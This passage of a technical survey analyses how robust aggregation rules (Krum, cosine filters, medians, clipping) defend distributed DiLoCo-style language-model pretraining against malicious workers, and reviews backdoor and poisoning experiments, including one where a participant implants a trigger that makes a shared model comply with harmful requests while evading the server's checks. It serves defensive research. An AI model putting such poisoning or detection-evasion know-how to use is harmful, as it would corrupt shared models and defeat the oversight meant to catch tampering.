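With one possible attacker among eight workers, Krum selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to its five nearest neighbors. If all eight updates, including a malicious one, have length r and are at right angles to each other, every total is 10r². The totals are then tied, and an arbitrary choice would select the malicious update one time in eight.

Krum still rejects updates that are too long. A malicious update of length 2r at right angles to the rest has a total squared distance of 25r², so Krum won't select it. Model replacement needs an update about eight times the normal length, which would be even easier to detect.

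A worker that sent only zeros would have a total squared distance of 5r², compared with 9r² for each honest worker, so Krum would select the zeros and the model would not change. A server using Krum in this setting also needs a check for very short updates.

Even without an attacker, Krum discards seven of the eight honest updates. The one it keeps is 0.94r from the honest average, more than twice the average's length. Blanchard and colleagues' proof limits honest scatter to 23 percent. For updates of equal length, that requires a similarity of about 0.95 between workers, far above the values reported for AdamW.

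### Filters based on direction

A cosine filter rejects an update that points too far from a reference direction, such as the average of the other workers' updates. If all the updates are at right angles to each other, each one has a cosine similarity of zero to that average. A threshold above zero then rejects every honest update, and a threshold below zero accepts a malicious update at right angles to the honest ones.

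The filter is more useful when honest workers' updates are slightly similar. If each pair of updates has a similarity of 0.1, an honest update from one of eight workers scores 0.21 against the average of the other seven, because averaging cancels some of the differences among them. The 2023 DiLoCo measurements suggest that these scores would vary little when the workers' data is identically distributed. An update unrelated to the others would then score near zero and might stand out. An honest update with its sign reversed would score about −0.21, and one that pointed directly against the average of the others would score −1.

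But a score of 0.21 constrains an update very little, because the component at right angles to the reference can still be 98 percent as long as the update itself. The filter can show that an update contains some of the common direction, but not that the rest is harmless.

Each worker's update should be compared with the average of the other workers' updates, because a long update can pull an average that includes it toward itself, which raises its score. If all the updates are at right angles to each other, one that is three times the normal length has a cosine of 0.75 with an average that includes it, while each honest update has a cosine of 0.25. Clipping all updates before the comparison also limits this effect.

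Cosine filters are most likely to reject honest workers with unusual data, since differences between workers' data make their updates less similar and the similarity more variable. A threshold that works early in training may also fail later. With Streaming DiLoCo's two workers, a threshold of zero would have rejected both near the end, when the similarity between their updates was about −0.1. Checking layers separately might help in the first transformer layer, where honest workers' updates were more similar, but it wouldn't make the other layers easier to check.

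### Medians and trimmed means

Coordinate-wise rules such as the median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so the angles between whole updates don't determine what these rules keep. Suppose eight workers each change a set of weights that no other worker changes, which puts their updates at right angles. At least seven of the eight values for any weight are then zero, so both rules discard everything the workers learned.

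The workers' updates would also be nearly at right angles to each other if every worker changed all the weights by independent, normally distributed amounts. The median would then keep much more, and its cosine similarity with the honest average would be about 0.86. Near-zero similarity between updates is therefore not enough to predict how much useful training a median would discard.

Experiments on merging and compression give some evidence of what honest updates look like. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives to averaging on a model with 178 million weights, using eight workers and H = 30. TIES removes the smallest changes from each update, then averages, for each weight, only the changes whose sign matches the weighted majority. DARE removes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. With 10 percent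 of the changes removed, TIES had a loss of 2.997 and DARE 2.993, both close to the loss with plain averaging. Both did worse as they removed more.

Horoi and colleagues attributed the good results at 10 percent to the small difference from plain averaging. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues had used a sign-based rule to remove half of each worker's changes, which raised perplexity by only 0.39 percent with eight workers. Removing three quarters raised it by 1.66 percent. But in 2025, Douillard and colleagues found that setting changes to zero was significantly worse than leaving them in, especially when the changes were chosen at random. Those runs usually had two workers, so there were fewer other updates to make up for what one lost. None of these methods is a median or was designed to stop attackers, but the results suggest that useful training is spread over many weights, so that discarding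 a small part of an update does little harm and the harm grows when most of it is discarded.

A median still limits the effect of extreme values well. In the example with normally distributed changes, one malicious worker among eight can shift the median by only about 0.18r on average, however long its update is. Clipping updates to length r and taking a plain average limits the shift even more, to 0.125r, but requires setting a length limit in advance, which the median does not.

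### Norm clipping

Clipping shortens any honest update longer than r without changing its direction. It doesn't compare the directions of different updates, so even when their similarity is low, one malicious worker among eight can move the average by at most 0.125r.

That movement is larger relative to honest training when the honest updates are less alike, because they partly cancel one another while the cap on the attacker stays the same. If honest updates were identical, the average would have length r and the attacker's maximum contribution would be an eighth of it. When they are at right angles, the average is only 0.35r long, so the same contribution is about 35 percent of its length. At a similarity of 0.1, it is about 27 percent.

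Clipping still limits a single oversized update, but it can't identify a malicious update of normal length, and a small malicious change repeated every round adds up. The shared part of honest training also adds up, even if it is too small to make two workers' updates look similar in any one round.

### Copies from colluding workers

Because honest workers' updates have low similarity, near-identical updates stand out. Two copies of an update have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0, while honest updates are about 1.41r apart. A server can look for such pairs directly. The outlier filter that Data and Diggavi used could also detect them, because two copies among eight updates nearly double the largest scatter in any direction.

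Krum, by contrast, favors copies. If it allows for two malicious workers among eight, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbors and selects the update with the lowest score. Two copies each score 6r², while an honest update at right angles to the rest scores 8r², so Krum selects one of the copies. A server that uses Krum should therefore check for duplicates first.

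Suppose three of eight workers collude and the server clips every update to length r. If the colluders send identical updates, they together move the average by 0.375r, more than the 0.28r from five honest updates at right angles to one another. If the server required the colluders' updates to be at right angles as well, they could move the average by at most 0.22r. A rule allowing a similarity of up to 0.5 would let them move it by up to 0.31r. Rejecting only near-identical copies therefore protects less than it may seem to, but a stricter limit risks excluding honest workers with similar data. Two honest workers that received the same batches by mistake could also trigger the check.

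Honest workers using MT-DAO produce closely aligned updates. This makes unusual directions easier to detect, but copied updates would be harder to recognize, so a defender would have to set the two checks differently for each inner optimizer.

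## Later versions of DiLoCo and who runs the workers, 2024 to 2026

A server can compare updates directly if all workers started from the same weights, took the same number of local steps and sent everything they changed. The original DiLoCo meets all three conditions. Most of its successors give up at least one to save bandwidth, avoid waiting or keep training when machines fail.

| Version and main change | Same starting weights | Same number of steps for every worker | Whole update sent at once |
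|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Streaming DiLoCo: sends a few layers at a time | No | Yes | No |
| Eager updates: other workers' updates arrive a round late | No | Yes | Yes |
| SparseLoCo: sends only the largest changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoLoCo: changes H during training | Yes | Yes, within a round | Yes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo: workers run at their own pace | No | No | No |
| Factored Gossip DiLoCo: workers synchronize only approximately | No | Yes | Yes |

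The papers on these methods describe how the workers' copies of the model and their messages change, but they address slow links and failing machines rather than dishonest workers. The points below about catching or limiting dishonest workers are therefore inferences from the algorithms.

### Part of the model at a time

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments of a few transformer layers each and synchronizes them on staggered schedules. With H = 100 and two fragments, workers exchange each fragment every 100 local steps, one starting at step 100 and the other at step 150. Staggering lowers peak traffic because workers never exchange the whole model at once, but it doesn't reduce total traffic.

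Workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each worker applies the outer optimizer to the last synchronized version of the fragment and blends the result with its current weights. To shrink the messages, workers send each number in four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality from this, even with models of a billion weights.

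Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, report how much data was exchanged in training a model with a billion weights on 25 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, about 400 times less than the 441 terabytes for data-parallel training, and reached almost the same loss. Using H = 100 and four bits per number instead of 16 would account for the whole 400-fold reduction.

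For a defender, the main change is that the server never has a whole update at one moment, so any length limit has to apply to fragments. Suppose a model has 36 fragments and the server applies the old whole-model limit C to each. Changes to different fragments are at right angles to one another, so over a full cycle a worker's changes could reach a combined length of √36 = 6 times C. A limit of C/6 per fragment restores the old total. It also prevents a worker from concentrating its whole allowance on a few layers.

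The way workers add up their updates also affects whether they can check them. A typical allreduce passes partial sums from machine to machine, so no participant sees another's separate update, and nobody can clip it or include it in a median. In Streaming DiLoCo, workers send their separate 4-bit updates and the receivers add them up at full precision, so a receiver could check each update before adding it. All receivers would have to apply the same rule to the same messages, or their copies of the model would diverge.

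### Updates that arrive a round late

Kale and colleagues let the exchange of updates take as long as a full round of local steps. In the simplest version, each worker starts its next round immediately. At the end of that round, it applies the averaged update from the round before. In the eager version, each worker combines its own newest update with the other workers' updates from the previous round.

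In tests with two workers, the eager version's loss rose by 2 percent as H increased from 30 to 500. The simple version's loss rose by 6 percent as H increased from 5 to 500, and it needed a much lower outer learning rate to stay stable. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, eager updates required 0.4 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 471.5 for data-parallel training.

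The workers' copies are never synchronized exactly, and Kale and colleagues found no benefit in averaging them from time to time. Each worker therefore computes its pseudo-gradient from starting weights that only it holds. A server that receives every update separately could work out those weights, because they depend only on the initial model and the updates sent since, but it would have to store a set of weights and a momentum buffer for each worker. It couldn't do this if the updates were combined by an allreduce that reveals only totals.

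The delay also gives a defender time to test updates. Other workers don't apply an update until a round after its sender finished it, so a server could test it in whatever time is left in that round after the transfer. In standard DiLoCo, every worker would have to wait for the test.

### Only the largest changes

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced SparseLoCo, in which workers send only a small part of each update and keep the rest for later. After its local steps, a worker does the following:

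1. It multiplies the contents of a private buffer by 0.95 and adds the new pseudo-gradient.
2. In each block of 4,096 weights, it selects the largest entries in the buffer, for example 128 of them, and rounds them to 2-bit codes.
3. It sends these entries and subtracts them from the buffer. The remainder stays there for later rounds.

SparseLoCo then averages the workers' messages and applies the result to the shared weights without outer momentum. With 512 million weights, eight workers and H = 15, it reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data-parallel training. Each message was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues found that the private buffers have much the same effect as outer momentum. Without outer momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87.

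Because of the buffer, a message reflects work from more than one round. Suppose a weight changes by 0.1 in every round but is never among the largest entries. After ten rounds its buffer entry is 0.80, and it can approach 2.0, which is 20 times the change in a single round. An honest message can therefore contain values much larger than any change the worker made in that round. Reproducing the message requires the worker's buffer from the start of the round. Without it, a checker would have to rerun about 90 earlier rounds before the missing part shrank to 1 percent of its original size.

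Sparse messages are also harder to compare. If two workers each chose 128 of 4,096 entries at random, they would have about four in common, and a median over eight such messages would discard nearly everything. Honest workers with similar data probably overlap more.

A server can reject messages with too many entries, so that each malicious message can change only about 3 percent of the weights. The server still needs norm clipping, because the sender computes the values that the 2-bit codes stand for and could make them very large.

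Removing the shared momentum, as SparseLoCo does, helps the defender. Under DiLoCo, about 81 percent of a bad update's direct effect comes after the round in which it arrives. Under SparseLoCo, all of the direct effect comes in that round, so a test of the new weights covers it, and there is no shared buffer to repair afterward.

### Rounds of different lengths

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, adjust H while training runs. After each round, their controller computes D, the mean squared length of the workers' pseudo-gradients, and a measure of their agreement,

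C = k × (length of the average pseudo-gradient)² / D.

For eight updates of equal length, C is 8 if they are identical, 1 if they are at right angles to each other and 0 if they cancel out. The controller compares D and C with their values in earlier rounds, allowing for changes in the learning rate. If both look normal, it can try a longer round. If the updates have become unusually long or agree less, it shortens the rounds. In experiments that included pretraining a model with 215 million weights, AutoLoCo needed 27 percent fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo and had a lower average training loss.

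A single worker can influence H for all workers, because its update counts toward both D and C. If one of eight updates is ten times as long as the others, D rises to about 13 times its normal value. The controller could then shorten the rounds, which would use up the bandwidth it was meant to save. Clipping updates before computing D limits this effect. If honest updates all have length r and the server clips at r, one worker among eight can't raise D and can lower it by at most an eighth.

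The clipping limit also has to change with H. AutoLoCo already estimates how much movement to expect by adding up the inner learning rates over a round, and a server could scale its clipping limit in the same way.

The method also adjusts outer momentum so that it decays at a similar rate per local step whatever the length of the round. If the normal setting is 0.9, a round twice as long uses 0.81 and a higher outer learning rate, up to a set cap. In the pretraining runs, He and colleagues did not scale down the updates from longer rounds to compensate. If rounds stay at twice the normal length, an update of a given size can eventually move the weights up to twice as far under their formula as it would in normal rounds.

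### Workers at their own pace

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) no longer requires workers to stay synchronized. A central program, the syncer, handles one fragment of the model at a time. It waits for a minimum number of workers to report, gives slower ones a little longer if the schedule allows, and then combines the fragments from all that have responded. A failed worker picks up the current fragments when it returns.

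*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulates training on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. Data-parallel training that could continue on the remaining machines after a failure spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for eight decoupled workers. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the paper reports an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1 percent for decoupled training and 64.4 percent for data-parallel training.

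The simulated failures are chips that stop, slow down or take time to return. A compromised worker may keep running normally but send wrong values. The syncer can look for these values because it receives each worker's fragments separately. But an honest worker that has just recovered may also look like an outlier, because it missed some updates and trained from older weights.

Proceeding without all the workers also increases the influence of those that remain. If only three of eight report in time, a malicious worker among them counts for a third of an equally weighted average instead of an eighth. If only two report, comparing their updates can't show which one is wrong.

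The average isn't equally weighted, however. The syncer gives each worker a weight of

(tokens processed)² / (steps taken),

using counts that the workers report themselves. If one of eight otherwise equal workers reports twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, its share of the average rises from 12.5 to 36 percent. A faulty counter would have the same effect as a false report. The syncer could cap each worker's share or check the counts against the known speed of its hardware.

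### No exact synchronization

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which Pluralis Research published in June 2026, splits synchronization into two parts. While workers train, they average in the background the weights they had at the end of the previous round. At the end of the current round, they can also average their newest pseudo-gradients, but this requires them to wait for one another. Each part can use either a global average or gossip, in which workers form random pairs and each pair averages its values.

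With eight workers, one exchange in pairs reduces the expected squared distance from the overall average to about 43 percent of what it was. For a simplified version with SGD in both loops, the paper bounds the mean squared distance between two workers by

2η²σ²HF.

F is 1 for standard DiLoCo and 2 when workers average only their weights, globally and in the background. It exceeds 2 when they use pairs for both parts. Honest workers may therefore be farther apart than under DiLoCo, but the bound still grows only linearly with H. In tests on models with up to about a billion weights, training progress was comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's.

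The paper states that gossip copes better with broken links, because a missed exchange weakens the averaging but doesn't abort the round. The design also means that when workers use pairs for both parts, no one can compare all the updates in one place. Each worker sees only one other worker's values, so it can't check them against a majority. A dishonest worker could also send different values to different partners, who would notice only if they compared records.

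Workers can still protect themselves by limiting how far a partner can move them. If each worker accepts a difference of at most C, a malicious partner can move a worker by up to C/2 in one exchange, which shifts the average of eight workers by up to C/16. Later exchanges spread the change to the others.

Using a global average for the background part combines all the workers' weights, but if an allreduce computes that average, it may still reveal only the total.

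### One operator's own sites

How much these changes matter depends on who runs the workers. When one company owns every site, a bad update means someone has compromised a site or its hardware is producing wrong results. The company chooses all the software and hardware, so it can reasonably use the token counts its workers report, as Decoupled DiLoCo does.

Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If each region were one worker, one bad worker would be a quarter of the total. By the lower bound given earlier, the smallest possible c would then be 1/2, three times its value with one bad worker in eight.

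A run's risk, and so its place on this scale, depends on who controls each cluster, not on how far apart the clusters are. This applies even to Core Automation's run in November 2026, which connected clusters about 9,000 miles apart. Two companies sharing a building could still have good reason to check each other's updates.

### Known partners

Partners in a joint run know who the others are and can hold them to a contract, but each controls its own machines, so a bad update may come from a dishonest insider. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* is partly aimed at collaborators under separate administration. The lack of a central comparison would matter more for them than within one company.

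INTELLECT-1, a model from the company Prime Intellect, falls between a partnership and open participation. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens with H = 100 and 8-bit updates. Workers trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so they exchanged updates only about every 45 minutes.

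Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could contribute to Prime Intellect's training only by renting graphics processors that the company had selected, through its platform. This gave the company some control over the hardware even when it didn't know the contributor well. The company planned to let people use their own hardware later, which would weaken that control.

### Open participation

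In an open run, anyone may send a bad update. The largest open run to use full copies of the model and local steps is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a model with 72 billion weights. It used SparseLoCo with Gauntlet, a system that checks and rewards contributions, and let participants join and leave during training.

Reports differ on how many participants trained Covenant-72B. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) gives about 20, each with eight B200 graphics processors, while TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* gives more than 70, and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. The lower figure may count only participants active at the same time.

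Open rules don't guarantee that many people can join. *Orion-100B*, from Macrocosmos, a company with a competing approach, says that the hardware for Covenant-72B cost each participant about $50 per hour and that this excluded almost everyone. The same cost could discourage someone from joining under many names, since renting the hardware for four of 20 participants would cost about $4,800 a day. But it would do so only if the checks can catch participants that send updates without doing the training.

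Turnover makes worker momentum less useful, because someone who returns under a new name starts with no history. Robust rules require a limit on the share of malicious workers, which open registration by itself doesn't provide.

More honest workers would dilute each malicious update, but adding workers also makes DiLoCo less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this trend held up to 10,000 workers, DiLoCo would need about six times as much compute as centralized training.

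Some projects do not require every participant to hold a full copy of the model. *Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, in which each participant held only one stage of a model with 8.6 billion weights. The run was open to anyone, and 330 machines, most with consumer graphics processors, took part over 40 days. It had far more participants than Covenant-72B but a much smaller model. Participants passed intermediate results between stages during training, so a dishonest participant could corrupt a computation that others depended on, even without sending an update for the whole model.

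Macrocosmos also divides the model between machines. Its Orion-100B has 100 billion weights and ran on 48 A100 graphics processors in five US data centers, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. It is larger than Covenant-72B, but the number of data centers doesn't show how many independent parties controlled the machines. The reported hourly prices, $1.25 for one processor and about $20 for a full copy of the model, suggest that each copy used 16 processors and that there were three copies. One bad machine could then affect a third of the run.

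CrowdGPT, a volunteer project, was at a much earlier stage in December 2026. Its *Crowd-v1* model has about 658 million weights, which the project released with random starting values for volunteers to train together. The model's description specifies neither H nor a rule for combining updates. It includes checksums that let volunteers confirm they have the correct starting weights, but checking the updates they send back would require a separate method.

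## Attack experiments that vary local training or target language models, 2025 and 2026

The DiLoCo papers include no attackers, so experimental evidence on attacks must come from other systems. One experiment from October 2026 directly varies the number of local steps, H. Others vary the server's learning rate or the attacker's effort, or test attacks on language models during fine-tuning.

### One, two and five local steps

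*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for a variant of federated averaging that gives more weight to workers with a high loss. Each worker multiplies its update by its loss before sending it. An honest worker with difficult data may therefore send a long update, so the server can't treat length alone as suspicious.

The server holds 20 labeled examples of each class. For handwritten digits, it computes the update that each digit's examples would produce, then approximates every worker's update as a mixture of those ten updates. An honest worker's update should be close to such a mixture because the worker's data is a mixture of the ten digits. The server first rejects updates of implausible scale, then those whose best-fitting mixture misses the largest share of their squared length. In the attack runs, it rejected four updates per round, the actual number of malicious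 updates.

To test the effect of H, the researchers trained a digit classifier with about 159,000 weights for 1,000 rounds. Each round included ten honest workers and four malicious ones, so 29 percent of the updates were malicious. The honest workers came from a pool of 100 whose data had different proportions of each digit. The rejection rates below are averages over seven attacks.

| | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 5 |
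|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical honest update that no mixture reproduces | 0.139 | 0.246 | 0.358 |
| Malicious updates rejected | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| Honest updates rejected | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Accuracy with no attack | 93.95% | 94.98% | 96.06% |
| Accuracy under the most harmful attack | 92.35% | 91.33% | 91.45% |

The first row compares each update with the server's own examples, whereas the honest spread compares it with other workers' updates. The first row rises because the mixture argument is exact only for a single step. From the second step on, each worker computes gradients at its own weights, so the gradients no longer combine in the same simple way.

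The server always rejects four updates, so whenever it misses a malicious one, it rejects an honest one instead. The higher rejection rate for honest workers therefore isn't separate evidence of harm.

Most of the misses come from two attacks, sign flipping and "fall of empires". At H = 1, the defense caught only 58 percent of the malicious updates in the first and 59 percent in the second, but about 95 percent or more in each of the other five attacks. If it did as well against those five at H = 5, it would have caught only about 30 percent on average in these two, close to the 29 percent it would catch by rejecting four of the 14 updates at random.

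"Fall of empires" was the most harmful attack at every H. Each malicious worker sends the average of the honest updates multiplied by -3, so four of them outweigh ten honest workers if the server accepts every update. Five local steps cut the classifier's error rate from 6.1 to 3.9 percent with no attack, but raised it from 7.7 to 8.6 percent under this one. The other five attacks barely reduced accuracy at any H.

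### Why the 2024 experiments went the other way

In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved as H rose from 5 to 35. Their results differ from those of Sun, Liu and colleagues partly because of the learning rate. Allouah and colleagues set it to 1/H, so workers' models moved about as far in a long round as in a short one, whereas Sun, Liu and colleagues kept it at 0.1. With H = 5 and a learning rate of 0.02, the five steps together would move a model about as far as one step at 0.1, and the first row of the table would probably stay near 0.139.

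The *FUSE* experiment also had no sampling noise, because each worker used all its data at every step. In the 2024 bound, local steps help only by averaging out such noise, so the bound predicts no gain from them here.

The defenses also differ. The 2024 defense compared workers with one another, so it could benefit when their updates became less noisy. The newer defense compares workers with directions that the server computes from its own examples, and it works less well once honest workers have moved far enough for the mixture argument to fail. The *FUSE* result therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem.

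DiLoCo resembles each experiment in a different way. It keeps a full learning rate in long rounds, as in *FUSE*, but its workers train on random batches, so there is noise to average out. Applying the results for five steps to 500 would also be a very large extrapolation, especially from one small classifier and one random seed. Most of the drop in detection came between H = 1 and H = 2, and the figures don't show whether detection would keep falling with more steps.

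The *FUSE* test, like the 2024 tests, kept the number of rounds fixed, so a larger H meant more training. That extra training explains at least part of the rise in accuracy without an attack, and it makes harm per training step hard to compare.

None of the seven attacks in the H test was tailored to this defense. In a separate test on color photographs, Sun, Liu and colleagues found that a tailored attack lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 65.6 percent. It is still unclear how well such an attack would work with more local steps.

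### The server's learning rate

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test bench for backdoor attacks because earlier papers used such different settings that their results were hard to compare. In its main image tests, a tenth of all workers were malicious. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 clean rounds. Each worker held at most 500 examples, so one pass in batches of 64 took no more than eight steps.

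In one test, Dao and colleagues varied the server's learning rate, which corresponds to DiLoCo's outer learning rate. A fixed patch in an image triggered the backdoor, and the server used plain averaging. With a higher learning rate, the backdoor developed faster and reached a higher success rate during the attack, but it also faded faster afterward. At a learning rate of 0.1, it developed slowly and lasted longer. They recommend a learning rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

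A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose malicious workers push the weights by the same amount every round, and honest updates would undo a tenth of the displacement per round at a server rate of 1. Because the server rate multiplies both the push and the correction, it changes how fast the weights move but not where they would end up after a long attack.

| Server learning rate | Displacement after 30 rounds of attack, as a share of its eventual size | Share left 30 clean rounds after a long attack |
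|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 96% | 4% |

For DiLoCo, this suggests that a large outer step should speed up both the damage and the recovery. But the server in this test had no momentum, so poisoned updates stopped acting on the model as soon as the attack ended, while DiLoCo's outer momentum keeps applying them. If the same attack lasts only three rounds, a server with a rate of 0.7 and no momentum moves the model by 2.0 times the malicious contribution to one round's average update, and recovery starts at once. With DiLoCo's momentum of 0.9, the displacement is 5.0 times that contribution when the attack ends and reaches 5.7 times two rounds later. The experiment doesn't show how a real backdoor would behave in that interval, or what happens with rounds of hundreds of steps.

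Fast recovery also depends on honest clients' data counteracting the backdoor. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to backdoor a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and a 12-layer transformer that classified the sentiment of tweets. In both models, the backdoor still worked more than 95 percent of the time after 200 clean rounds.

The same test bench compared defenses against two attacks: repeated poisoning, in which malicious workers took part whenever the server happened to select them, and enlarged updates in a single round. The figures are backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10 with the fixed patch, averaged over 30 rounds.

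| Rule | Repeated poisoning | One round of enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Norm clipping stopped the enlarged updates completely but only slightly weakened an attacker that repeatedly sent updates of ordinary length. Krum was instead vulnerable to the enlarged updates, and Dao and colleagues attribute this to those updates lying close to one another.

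These tests didn't vary H, so they can't show how fewer and longer rounds would affect a repeated attack.

### Attackers that do extra work

A malicious worker doesn't have to take exactly H local steps, and a long round gives it more time for extra computation. In *POLAR*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker that controls less than 10 percent of the workers and does much more computation per round than an honest worker. The attacker trains both a clean and a poisoned copy of the model, then tests many candidate updates before sending one.

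The extra work helped mainly when the server had a defense. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the backdoor in a standard image classifier succeeded 90.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 90.2 percent for an earlier attack that searched less. Against a defense called FLARE, the figures were 73.6 and 59.9 percent. The two attacks also search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of additional training.

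A deadline for each round limits this kind of effort, but it has to leave honest workers time for their H steps. An attacker with ordinary hardware has time for about one step before it must reply when H = 1, and about 500 when H = 500, which it can divide between training and testing. The attacker could also prepare in earlier rounds, although the shared weights will have changed by the time it sends the result.

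### Attacks on language models

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*, tested whether one malicious participant could undo the safety training that developers had given three language models. The participant implanted a trigger that made the shared model comply with harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time without lowering performance on ordinary tasks. The server checked for poor performance and for harmful answers, but the two checks together had a detection rate of only 7 percent.

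In an earlier workshop version, Tang and colleagues reported attack success rates above 70 percent and detection rates below 5 percent with a few attackers on the openly available LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 model families.

These attacks targeted models that had already gone through pretraining and safety training. An online summary of Tang and colleagues' work mentions LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The summary also names local SGD and the INTELLECT-1 setup as targets. Neither the summary nor the paper's abstract gives the number of local steps, H, so we can't tell from the result whether a larger H helps the attacker. The result is still a warning against having a server rely on tests of the model's ordinary behavior between rounds.

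How often the server checks updates also matters. If each malicious update had an independent 7 percent chance of detection, the server would need about 14 rounds on average to catch the attacker once. That is 14 local steps at H = 1 but 7,000 at H = 500. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an attack that passes a test once will often pass it again.

A defense did much better in a related setting. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organizations that fine-tune a language model together without a central server, each exchanging small sets of added weights with its neighbors. Without the defense, one malicious participant could make its neighbors' models refuse prompts containing a secret trigger, with a success rate of 48 to 63 percent. When each participant tested what its neighbors sent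 before averaging it in, the success rate fell to at most 2.2 percent. Rejecting exactly the malicious participants would have lowered the rate by at most another 0.6 percentage points.

The two results can't be used to rank the defenses, because the attacks had different aims and the second group of participants had no server. But the second result is encouraging for versions of DiLoCo that synchronize in pairs, which also lack a central check. It is unclear whether the same filter would work on whole models after hundreds of pretraining steps, since those updates change every weight rather than a small added set.

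### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no test of a malicious worker in DiLoCo-style pretraining with H in the hundreds. The nearest work differs in at least one important respect:

- *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) includes malicious workers in character-level language modeling, but the workers appear to send single gradients.
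- Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, attack training after the pretraining stage, in a system that splits the model itself between participants.
- *Bant* (2025) extends a robust method to local steps and reports that convergence suffers in proportion to the length of the round, but this is a mathematical analysis and not a test of DiLoCo.
- *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) leaves multiple local steps to future work.

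Even for fine-tuning, *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on jointly trained language models underexplored.

A direct test could use the scale of the original DiLoCo experiments, with 150 million weights and eight workers, one of them malicious. Every run would take the same number of local steps, say 64,000 per worker, and only H would change. An attack that lasts 1,000 steps then covers very different numbers of rounds:

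| H | Rounds in the whole run | Rounds in a 1,000-step attack | Local steps until outer momentum halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 50 | 1,280 | 20 | 330 |
| 500 | 128 | 2 | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 1 | 6,600 |

Experiments that vary the number of local steps, H, need to define the attacker's limits carefully. At each H, the server could clip updates at the 95th percentile of honest update lengths, and the attacker could use the full limit. This gives the attacker the same allowance relative to honest workers in each round, but not the same total over the run. A second set of runs should therefore keep the total length of the attacker's updates the same at every H. The attacker should also have the same computing time per local step at every H. Attacks could last for a single round, 1,000 steps or the whole run, because persistent and one-time attackers may benefit from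 opposite choices of H.

Each value of H also needs a run with no attacker. Horoi and colleagues note that DiLoCo's performance worsens as H grows even when every worker is honest. Without that run, this decline would look like damage from the attack.

The learning rate should stay fixed in some runs and fall as 1/H in others. Comparing them would show whether the disagreement between the 2024 and 2026 experiments comes from step size. Some runs should also leave out outer momentum, because its effect lasts for more local steps when H is larger. Other runs could give the workers different kinds of text, to separate the effects of batch noise from those of unequal data.

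Harm can be measured in at least two ways. One is how much the loss on held-out text rises compared with the clean run at the same H. Another is to plant a harmless test backdoor, such as a rare phrase that makes the model produce a particular neutral word, and measure how often it works when the attack ends and again after several thousand more clean steps.

Detection is harder to compare fairly. If the server wrongly flags 5 percent of honest updates, seven honest workers cause about 22,400 false alarms over the run at H = 1 but only about 22 at H = 1,000. A fair comparison would fix the number of false alarms per run as well as the rate per update, and record how many malicious updates the server catches and how many training steps pass before the first catch. Logging the honest spread and the similarity between workers in the same runs would show whether either predicts detection.

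A first version could be limited to four values of H, two learning-rate rules, runs with and without one type of attack, and three random seeds, which makes 48 runs of a small model. One data center can simulate all the workers, because the experiment is about their updates, not the network between them.

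## Checking work done between synchronizations, 2021 to 2026

A defender can also check a worker's update without comparing it with other workers' updates. An auditor can redo part of the worker's training, and the server can test the update on text that no worker trained on, or cap the update's norm. These checks work with any number of local steps, but that number affects the resources they require and how much harm an attacker can do before being caught.

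### Redoing one gradient

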